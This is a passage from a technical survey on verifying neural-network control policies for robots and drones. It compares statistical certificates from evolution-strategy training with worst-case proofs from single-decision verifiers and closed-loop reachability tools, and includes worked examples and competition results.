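The verifier then draws new scenarios and flags every one in which the policy violates the constraint or earns less than γ, with a small tolerance. If it flags none, the algorithm returns the policy with its certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the flagged scenarios to Σ and resumes the search with smaller steps. The first round of search averages each perturbed policy's results over the worst scenarios, while later rounds use its lowest reward and largest violation.

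Curcio and colleagues also trained policies with 1% random noise on the sensors and motors. Training with noise took more search iterations but fewer calls to the verifier. They attribute this to the noise, which forces a policy to become robust even when Σ is small.

### Verified bounds and published averages

The main results are for simulated walking robots that must not fall or enter another unhealthy state. The table compares the verified reward bounds with the best averages that Curcio and colleagues collected from papers on deep reinforcement learning.

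| Task | Verified bound | Verified bound with noise | Best published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The first and last columns measure different things. The published figures are averages over 5 to 10 random seeds, taken at peak performance near the end of training. A humanoid that earns 12,000 in nine runs and falls after earning 1,000 in the tenth has an average of 10,900, but if it falls that often, its verified bound can't exceed 1,000. A bound above the best published average, as on Humanoid, is therefore impressive, but when the bound is below that average, as on Ant, we can't tell which policy earns more on average.

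SMC-ES had a much larger training budget, however. Its Humanoid policy took 16.6 hours to train on up to 1,000 processor cores, which the researchers estimate would be about 10,900 hours on one core. The deep reinforcement learning methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. A graphics processor does more work per hour than a core, but the gap is still very large, so the table can't show which method would do better with equal resources. Evolution strategies need many more simulated runs than gradient methods, and adding cores eventually stops helping. On a lighter task, going from 512 to 1,024 cores cut the time only from 1.36 to 1.02 hours.

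Curcio and colleagues' certificate permits falls in up to 1% of scenarios and covers only episodes of limited length. This is weaker than their claim that the policy guarantees the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state".

On six further tasks, the robots earn more reward by moving faster but must stay under a speed limit. SMC-ES certified a policy for each task, with no violations in the verification runs. When eight safe reinforcement learning methods were compared on these tasks, only two of the 48 combinations of method and task had an average violation of zero. SMC-ES gave up little reward to meet the safety requirement. Its verified bound on reward was 3% to 11% below the highest average reward of any competing method on five tasks, and 44% above it on the swimming task.

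Only six of 25 published policies passed the same test. Four of the six were for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and none were for Humanoid. Two of the six came from ARS, a random search method that Curcio and colleagues class as an evolution strategy, and the other four were among the 22 policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. A policy failed if the verifier found at least one violation, so some of the failed policies may still have a violation probability below 1%. The policies' training also rewarded the robots for staying healthy but did not require it.

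### What happens when the verifier gets many tries

SMC-ES may run its verifier on many candidates in turn, stopping at the first one that passes, so each unsafe candidate it tests could pass by chance. The papers do not include the short calculation of how much this weakens the stated confidence.

Suppose the algorithm makes 20 calls at δ = 0.01. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of certifying a policy whose violation probability exceeds 1% is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The actual chance can be close to this limit. If all 20 candidates have p just above 1% and each is given the 459-run test, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

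To bring the total back to 0.01, each call must use δ = 0.01/20 = 0.0005, which takes 757 clean runs. If the number of calls is unknown in advance, the k-th call can use δ = 0.01/(k(k + 1)). These values add up to no more than 0.01 however long the search continues. The first call then needs 528 clean runs and the twentieth needs 1,060.

The published correctness proof for SMC-ES makes no such correction. Curcio and colleagues take their verifier from Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*. The theorem, as they restate it, covers one call on one fixed condition. Their proof applies it to whichever call finally passes, using the same δ every time, and does not account for the earlier calls. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo restart verification after each failure and state that the guarantee covers only the final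 policy. Fresh runs are necessary because an old policy's clean runs are no evidence about a new one, but each new attempt is still another chance to pass a policy that should fail.

In practice, the stated 99% confidence probably holds for SMC-ES because of the surplus runs, though its proof doesn't give this reason. If every pass requires more than 1,000 clean runs, a policy with p above 1% passes with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Over twenty calls, these probabilities add up to less than 0.001, and the search could make about 230 calls before the total reached 0.01. An implementation that stopped at exactly 459 runs would not have this margin.

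A policy that fails in 2% of scenarios passes the 459-run test only about once in 10,000 attempts, so nearly all the risk of false certification comes from policies whose failure rate is just over the limit.

The same correction is necessary outside the loop. If an engineer trains 20 policies from different random seeds and deploys one that passes, the correction must cover at least 20 calls, even if each training run included only one.

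### Growing the region in which a policy is safe

SMC-ES takes the distribution of start states as given, but an engineer may want to know how large a region the policy can handle. Curr-ES (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo) enlarges this region during training. It starts with an ellipsoid of states in which a simple linear controller can be proved safe for a linear model of the plant, with a quadratic Lyapunov function like those in the previous section. Evolution then trains a neural policy until it passes the statistical test for start states spread evenly over the ellipsoid.

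The algorithm next stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the search and the test, starting from the current policy. If it finds a policy that passes, it moves on to another axis. Otherwise, it returns to the last verified policy and stops stretching that axis. The process ends when no axis can grow further. Each enlargement can involve several calls to the verifier, so the number of calls matters even more here than in SMC-ES.

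The two test systems were a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole, with 4 state variables) and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables). The verified regions were 6.14 and 224 times as large as the original ellipsoids, respectively. If these factors compare volumes, which the method tries to maximize, they differ mostly because the systems have different numbers of dimensions, since both factors correspond to axes that are about 57% longer on average.

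The comparison also mixes two kinds of guarantee. The original region comes from a proof about every state in it, for a model that omits nonlinear effects and disturbances, while the enlarged region comes from a test, run in a nonlinear simulator, that permits failures in 1% of scenarios.

Sampling starts evenly from a 12-dimensional ellipsoid also means that very few come from the middle, because a smaller ellipsoid with axes 68% as long has only 1% of the volume. Runs that start near the edge usually pass through the middle on the way to the target, so a serious fault there would still show up. But a low failure rate over the whole region is only weak evidence that runs starting close to the target rarely fail, and those runs may be the most common in use.

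For comparison, the researchers trained four variants of SAC, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Three of the variants add a safety-related penalty, constraint or backup controller. None of the four passed, with violation rates ranging from 2.6% to 48% in the original regions and from 7% to 54% in the enlarged ones. On the quadrotor, the variant with an explicit safety constraint did worst.

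The physical experiments compared two Curr-ES policies, one trained with noise, against the original linear controller. With the cart 28 cm from its target and no disturbance, the noise-trained policy settled it in 85 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The other neural policy took 941 steps and the linear controller 967. On the quadrotor, a powerful fan made the linear controller fail, while the noise-trained policy completed the course with the smallest tracking error.

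Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also tested policies from the first stage of training, which had passed verification for the original, smaller region. The first-stage cartpole policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the cartpole, and both first-stage quadrotor policies failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. So a policy can have a valid certificate and still fail on a slightly different plant. The researchers conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware and propose its size as a measure of readiness. However, their evidence can't separate the effect of region size from that of additional training, because the final policies had also trained for longer and on more counterexamples.

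### Very small networks on real hardware

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, the same researchers and a colleague then studied how small a verified network can be. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. The smallest cartpole network has about 20 parameters and the largest quadrotor network about 1,600.

One reason to start with a small network is that shrinking a larger one after verification changes its actions and invalidates the certificate. The finished policies occupied 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory on a low-power microcontroller. The slowest took 0.26 ms per decision, and decisions were at least 10 ms apart.

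The researchers tried five network sizes, each at 50 and 100 decisions per second, which gave ten policies per method on each system. A "residual" policy adds the network's output to the command of a fixed linear controller, so the network only has to learn a correction.

| Training method | Cartpole policies verified | Quadrotor policies verified |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
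| Evolution strategy, residual | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deep RL | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deep RL, residual | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Deep reinforcement learning did badly even on an easier test, which checked safety in the original region and left out the reward bound. However, it trained for only about 3 hours on one core. The evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores, took 1 to 4 hours on the cartpole and sometimes more than 10 on the quadrotor, and could learn from the verifier's counterexamples. The results show that the evolutionary procedure as a whole, including its larger computing budget, outperformed deep reinforcement learning as the researchers ran it.

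Among the verified quadrotor policies from the plain evolution strategy, those with more neurons tended to have smaller safe regions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a search direction when there are many weights. But the smallest networks, with two or sometimes four neurons per layer, failed verification.

The hardware tests used the best verified policy of each kind. On the cartpole, only the plain evolved policy reliably stabilized the pole at both 50 and 100 decisions per second. The evolved residual policy oscillated slightly at 50 and persistently at 100, and the one verified policy from ordinary deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable.

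The quadrotor result is more troubling because the residual policy crashed at both decision rates, even though residual policies had the best record in verification. The plain evolved policy completed its course, although it had flown worse than the residual policy in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. The researchers blame the residual policy's fixed linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the drone and which the network could not adapt to the real drone. The experiment was small, with one policy of each kind per decision rate, but it shows that the pass rate in simulation is a poor guide to which design will work on hardware.

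### Is a probabilistic guarantee enough?

The VESPA paper, which presents a method that refines a policy by reinforcement learning and checks it again, argues that probabilistic guarantees are not enough for safety-critical use. Curcio and colleagues offer such guarantees because they consider worst-case proofs infeasible for many of the systems people want to control.

There are two good reasons to accept VESPA's position. The first is the size of ε. All three papers on SMC-ES and its successors set ε no lower than 1%, which is far too high for a machine that runs thousands of times. The method allows a smaller limit but then needs more runs. Showing that violations occur in at most one scenario in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a violation. If each run takes a second, 1,000 cores need 77 minutes. For one in a billion, they need 53 days. Finding a policy that completes that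 many runs without a violation is harder, and none of the three papers attempts it.

The second reason is that the probability is an average over scenarios. In a simulator without noise, a policy that fails from one start state will fail from it every time. A warehouse cart that always leaves from the same dock could crash on every trip, even though its certificate correctly bounds failures at 1% of all possible starts. A worst-case guarantee would rule this out, however the starts are distributed within the permitted set.

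A statistical test needs only a simulator of the plant, whereas barrier functions and similar certificates usually need explicit equations for it. Esposito and colleagues designed a controller for a model with 1,276 equations and 152 continuous state variables, and obtained a statistical guarantee within a few hours on an ordinary workstation. The exact certificates in the previous section covered plants with at most 12 state variables. Ghosh and André report that non-probabilistic methods have trouble with black-box systems and neural networks. Their monitor for autonomous systems issues a statistical certificate after a set number of random trajectories are found safe, and reports any unsafe trajectory it finds.

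Curcio and colleagues also appeal to undecidability, which, as shown in the first section, does not rule out a proof for a particular policy. Their later work, *Micro Neural Policies*, gives more reason to look for one, because a cartpole with four state variables and a controller with four hidden neurons is a much smaller problem for a worst-case verifier than a humanoid. The paper reports no attempt at such a proof. A statistical certificate may be the best guarantee available for the humanoid for now, but concluding the same about the smallest cartpole policies would first require showing that a worst-case proof fails.

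## Proving what a neural policy does in a single decision

A worst-case proof has to use the network's weights, unlike a statistical test. It usually starts with a single decision rather than a whole run, and shows that the network avoids a given set of outputs for every input in a given region. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature for checking learned policies.

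### Writing a rule for one decision

One example is a robot that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The network receives the lidar readings and the position of the goal, and returns three scores: y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. A safety rule forbids it from ever choosing "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead.

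A verifier needs this rule as two sets. X contains the inputs to which the rule applies, for instance every combination of readings with a front distance below 0.5 m. Y contains the forbidden outputs, here those with y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂. The policy f breaks the rule exactly when

$$\exists x \in X:\quad f(x)\in Y.$$

The formula does not describe how the robot moves, so the verifier needs no model of the plant. If X is a small box around one measured state, the rule means that a limited amount of sensor noise cannot make the robot drive forward. Researchers check image classifiers in the same way, to see whether slight changes to the pixels can alter the label, so verifiers built for classifiers also work on policies.

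### Exact methods

Most of these tools were designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2 .$$

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the rule is y ≤ 1.5.

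A ReLU unit with input z and output h has two cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once a case is fixed for every unit, the whole network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can quickly find an input that violates the constraint or show that none exists for that combination of cases. Checking every combination means solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs for a network with n units.

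*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, by letting a unit's output temporarily violate the ReLU function. In the small network, the solver looks for an input with y > 1.5 and might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.6. This satisfies the linear constraints, but h₁ should be 0. The solver repairs such mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs alone don't give an answer. Here one split is enough. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the same holds with the inputs exchanged. Neither case allows y > 1.5, so the rule holds. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that the solver can often ignore many of the ReLU constraints, which cause most of the difficulty.

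Mixed-integer programming encodes the two cases with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, the constraints are

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le d,\qquad h\le z+1-d .$$

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and d = 0 forces h = 0. A solver can then maximize y directly and return 1.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

Both methods can take exponential time, and probably no method can avoid this in general. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

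Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. One way to do this is to let each input stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or not b or c", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could make every clause unit output 0 even when the formula has no solution, so two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists also determines whether the formula has a solution.

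NP-hardness describes the worst case. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### Bound propagation, and splitting when it fails

Bound propagation computes a range that is certain to contain every output, without searching for a violating input. The rule holds if that range contains no forbidden value. The simplest form passes an interval through each layer. In the small network, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2.

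This is sound, but it fails to prove y ≤ 1.5. The intervals allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, although one of them is always zero. Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into parts and computing new bounds for each. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the intervals give h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ = 0, so y ≤ 1. The other half gives the same bound, so the rule holds in both cases.

A verifier can also split an input's range. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0.5 gives y ≤ 1.5 on both halves, which is just enough for the proof. Splitting works well when there are few inputs, but an image has thousands.

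The summed output of 40 copies of this network, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 40, but interval bounds give 80. To prove that the sum is at most 60, the verifier must lower the bound by 20. Splitting one copy on the sign of x₁ − x₂ lowers the bound by 1 in both halves, so each branch needs 20 splits and the proof has 2²⁰ cases, about a million. A verifier that detected that the copies don't interact could treat them separately, but the units of a trained network usually share their inputs.

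### What linear relaxation adds

Intervals fail here because they forget that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Linear relaxation keeps track of this by bounding each unit with straight lines. If the variable d in the mixed-integer encoding may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to h ≤ (z + 1)/2 from above. Applying this to both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1 .$$

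The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without splitting. The sum of 40 copies is at most 40, so the million cases don't need to be checked. In a deep network, the method starts at the output and replaces each layer's units with their bounding lines until only the inputs remain. This takes little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

Other functions still need splits. If the small network also adds x₁ + x₂ to its output, the result is twice the larger input, which is at most 2. The relaxation bounds the output by 1 + x₁ + x₂, which is at most 3, and splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ lowers the bound to 2. Proving that the outputs of forty copies of this network sum to at most 100 again takes about a million cases.

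α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, improves the relaxation in two ways that explain its name. From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid bound on ReLU(z), and the choice matters. In the original network, slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units give y ≥ x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, while equal slopes give the exact bound y ≥ 0. The tool adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β part makes use of the splits. After a split on x₁ ≥ x₂, the quantity x₂ − x₁ cannot exceed 0, but a bound computed over the whole square of inputs is still 1. The tool adds β(x₁ − x₂), which is never negative in this half, and β = 1 brings the bound down to 0.

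Splitting remains necessary in practice. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately basic tool in their comparison, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of networks that recommend turns to keep aircraft from colliding, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties. The best three tools proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the 47 false ones.

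### Which networks current verifiers can handle

*Reluplex* also tested ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyze. In early work on this benchmark, checking a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds per property, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them, excluding start-up time.

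The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. A property is "open" if the verifier could neither prove nor refute it within the time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability test for a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
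| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual image networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network had no unresolved properties, partly because some of its properties let only a single pixel change. When the input region is small, most ReLU units keep a fixed sign, so the verifier has few cases to split. Control policies tend to be small networks with few inputs, but their rules cover wide ranges of sensor readings. Small networks are not always easy to verify. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the drone controller's 68 true properties.

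The transformer results warrant some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but ten of its answers elsewhere in the competition were marked incorrect.

The tools accept more kinds of network than they handle well. α,β-CROWN supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, as well as smooth units such as tanh. But Marzari and colleagues describe a problem with policies that have memory, which faster bounds will not solve. A recurrent policy's decision depends on a hidden state built up from everything it has observed. A verifier that bounds this state by a box also includes states that no real history could produce, and it may report violations that occur only in those states.

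Marzari and colleagues tested feedforward policies for small tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander, and found that bound-propagation tools outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The evolved cartpole and quadrotor policies in the previous section have about 20 to 1,600 parameters, which is easily small enough for a single-decision proof.

### Selecting from 300 trained policies

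An early study tested whether a verifier can pick safe policies from a large pool. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a camera capsule through a simulated colon. The network received the camera image reduced to a 4-by-4 grid of brightness values and chose to turn up, down, left or right, or to go straight.

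Close to the wall, reflected light brightens the image, so the researchers wrote four rules, one for each edge of the image. If the squares along an edge have brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares are between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not steer towards that edge.

In one study, researchers trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points, using either standard PPO or L-PPO, which adds a soft constraint on contact with the wall. They then used the verifier VeriNet to check the 300 policies from each method with the best success rates and fewest collisions.

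| Policies that break the rule | PPO | L-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bright above | 300 | 221 |
| Bright below | 246 | 198 |
| Bright on the left | 80 | 53 |
| Bright on the right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four rules | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon in every model the researchers tested them on, so success at the task did not reveal these failures. In one PPO policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe decision into an unsafe one.

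Three safe policies against none is weak evidence that L-PPO produces safe policies more often, because a method with a 1% pass rate would still yield none in 300 about 5% of the time. The counts for the separate rules are stronger evidence, especially 221 against 300 on the first. They also suggest that policies that satisfy one rule tend to break another. If violations of the rules were independent, the L-PPO counts would imply about ten fully safe policies instead of three. One possible reason is that a policy that steers less often in one direction must take other actions more often, which may break another rule.

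For an evolutionary population, the most useful property of a sound verifier is that its proof for a surviving policy is equally valid however many candidates failed first. A statistical test would need a correction for those repeated attempts.

But the verifier can only select from the policies the search produces. At a pass rate of 1%, a population of 50 contains no safe policy about 60% of the time, and the 300 policies here were already the best of a much larger pool. The search itself has to favour safe behaviour, as it did in L-PPO through a soft constraint.

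The unsafe share of a rule's input region can serve as a graded score for candidates that fail, but computing the unsafe part exactly is even harder than finding one violation. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. An approximate figure is good enough for ranking candidates if a sound verifier checks the final policy.

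The guarantee for the three safe colonoscopy policies is narrow. None of the four rules covers an image that contains a square with brightness 0.7, and brightness is only a stand-in for distance to the wall. Corsi and colleagues tested the policies only in simulation, and the training constraint allowed up to 500 steps of wall contact per episode on average.

### Safe decisions can still add up to an unsafe run

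A policy may obey a rule at every decision and still not keep the plant safe. Suppose the cart from the first section must brake fully whenever it is within 1 m of the wall, and a verifier proves that its network always does so. If the cart arrives at 9 m with a speed of 3 m/s, it needs 2.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall despite obeying the rule. The rule applies too late, and the proof doesn't establish which states the policy reaches. A rule can also forbid one bad action when the remaining actions are no better. For example, the lidar robot may obey its rule by turning left into a second obstacle.

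The cart's rule becomes adequate if it is derived from an invariant. Let I be the set of states from which the cart can still stop in time. Let X contain the states in I where accelerating for one more step could take the cart out of I, and let Y contain every action except full braking. If the network passes the check for this X and Y, the cart never leaves I, so a proof about single decisions covers every future step. Someone has to find I first, and the verifier would have to cover the curved edge of X with boxes.

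One of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, applies this idea to control tasks with two to six state variables. It joins the policy, a model of the plant and a learned safety certificate into one network, so an ordinary verifier can check whether a single step can leave the certified set. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Without such a certificate, the verifier has to track the reachable states from one decision to the next.

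## Proving that a neural policy stays safe over many steps

A verifier can follow a policy through time by storing a set that contains every state the plant might currently be in and updating that set at each decision. This is closed-loop reachability analysis. Let R₀ be a set that contains all the start states. Each round then has four steps:

1. Bound the network's actions over the current set Rₜ, using the methods for single decisions.
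2. Push all the states in Rₜ, all the actions within those bounds and all permitted disturbances through the plant model, and enclose the results in a new set Rₜ₊₁.
3. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state and that the plant passes through none between the two decisions.
4. Repeat from Rₜ₊₁ until the time horizon.

If every check passes, no run from R₀ breaks the constraint before the horizon. The guarantee normally ends there, but it extends to all future time if some later set lies entirely inside R₀, because runs from then on can only visit states the verifier has already checked.

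### Two steps with the cart

Give the cart from the first section a network with two ReLU units:

$$a = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(p+2v-8)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p+2v-11).$$

It accelerates at +1 m/s² when p + 2v is below 8 and brakes fully when p + 2v is above 11. Between those values, a = 9 − p − 2v, which brings the cart to a stop near 9 m. Suppose the cart is between 5 and 5.2 m, moving at 2 to 2.2 m/s.

Over this box, p + 2v lies between 9 and 9.6, so the network's action lies between −0.6 and 0. With the disturbance added, total acceleration lies between −0.7 and +0.1. In half a second, the cart can reach a position of at most 5.2 + 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 6.31 m and a speed of at most 2.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.25 m/s. The lower limits, 5.91 m and 1.65 m/s, are calculated the same way. The cart moves forward throughout, so its position between decisions never exceeds its position at the end of the half second.

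For the second step, the verifier starts from the new box. p + 2v lies between 9.21 and 10.81, the action lies between −1.81 and −0.21, and the cart ends between 6.50 and 7.42 m. It is still well short of the wall, so the two-step proof is complete. The first row of the table gives these results.

| Method | Position after 1 step (m) | Speed after 1 step (m/s) | Position after 2 steps (m) | Speed after 2 steps (m/s) |
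|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound network, then plant | 5.91–6.31 | 1.65–2.25 | 6.50–7.42 | 0.69–2.19 |
| Bound both together | 5.99–6.24 | 1.85–2.05 | 6.81–7.11 | 1.33–1.56 |
| True range | 5.99–6.24 | 1.85–2.05 | 6.84–7.08 | 1.33–1.56 |

After two steps, the simple method's speed range is almost seven times as wide as the true one. At the third step, the box is so large that the network could return any acceleration from −2 to +1. At the fourth, the box reaches 10.17 m and the verifier raises a false alarm, since no real run from these starting states goes beyond 9.2 m.

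### Why enclosures grow

Most of the error here comes from treating the action as independent of the state. The calculation combines the cart's highest speed with the gentlest braking, but this network brakes harder when the cart is faster. Substituting the policy into the plant equation gives v′ = 4.5 − 0.5p + 0.5w for these states, so the current speed cancels out.

A verifier can use this by treating the policy and the plant as one function and bounding that function's output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for single-decision proofs. The second row of the table shows the effect on the cart.

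The remaining error comes from the shape of the box. The box again includes a corner that no run reaches, where position and speed are both at their maximum, and the next step carries that corner forward.

A system that rotates its state by 45° per step shows how fast such errors can build up. If the initial set is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, the first step turns it into a diamond with corners on the axes, √2 from the origin. The smallest upright box around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this larger box, so the enclosure widens by a factor of √2 again. After ten steps, the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the real set and has 1,024 times its area, although the real set has not grown. This *wrapping effect* can make a proof fail even when the verifier bounds the network perfectly.

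### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A zonotope avoids the wrapping in this example. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m called generators, and contains every point

$$c+\xi_1 g_1+\dots+\xi_m g_m,\qquad -1\le \xi_i\le 1.$$

The verifier rotates a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and each generator. For the cart, two generators describe the initial box, and each step adds one for the disturbance. After two steps, the four-generator zonotope gives exactly the true ranges in the table because the network is linear over these states.

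But the list of generators grows, because each ReLU unit whose sign is not fixed over the set also adds one to cover the error of approximating the unit by a straight line. A network with 128 such units at every decision would add 3,840 generators over 30 decisions. Tools therefore merge generators from time to time, which makes the set larger again.

Zonotopes also have flat sides, so they fit poorly when a nonlinear plant bends the set. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that contains the error. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error of at most 0.0003 for angles up to 0.5 radians. Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate but get very large. A general polynomial of degree 5 has 126 terms in four variables and 6,188 in twelve.

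Splitting the start set helps with any representation, because smaller sets produce smaller errors. The parts are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the range of every variable produces 16 parts for a plant with four state variables and 4,096 for one with twelve.

Tools usually combine these techniques. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools from this year's friendly competition for verifying neural controllers in closed loop. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, but kept its polynomials linear in the state on every benchmark where it used Taylor models. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, so it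 tracks how the action depends on the state.

These choices affect how much splitting a proof needs. In one benchmark, a ReLU controller steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight. To prove that the cart stays within limits for 20 seconds, JuliaReach split the set of starting states into 240 boxes and took 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach used 12 boxes and took 3 seconds.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

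The competition has 12 benchmarks, four of which have more than one variant. The table shows a selection, with times in seconds. "Open" means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means the tool's results do not include the benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 6 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle reaching a goal | 4 | 50 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
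| Satellite-style attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | 20 | open | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | open |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | open |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller start set) | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | open | – | open |

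Two tools have now proved that a controller with 192 hidden neurons brings a 12-variable quadrotor to its target height within five seconds, which is encouraging for worst-case proofs. The computation required still depends heavily on the method. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six uncertain starting ranges by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

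CartPole is harder despite having only four state variables, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the rule covers ten seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too conservative for most tools. CORA's proof covers a start set with 40% of the original width in each dimension, or 2.6% of the volume. Statistically verified cartpole policies can have as few as four hidden neurons, but they also decide 50 or 100 times a second, so their small size may not be enough to make a worst-case proof easy.

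The docking benchmark remains unsolved. A spacecraft starts 70 to 106 m from its target along each axis and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit, but the start set probably contributes too. At its nearest corner, the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a 2% error in the enclosure would cause a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the rule when the range of initial velocities was halved, so the nonlinear limit alone does not prevent a proof. CORA's enclosure reportedly grows explosively over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs look stable.

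Finding a violation is usually much faster than proving safety. CORA and CROWN-Reach begin with random simulations, and all three tools in the table found a violation in the 12-variable airplane benchmark in under 7 seconds. Because ordinary simulations use rounded numbers, CORA and JuliaReach then confirm the violation by enclosing the violating run with sound set calculations.

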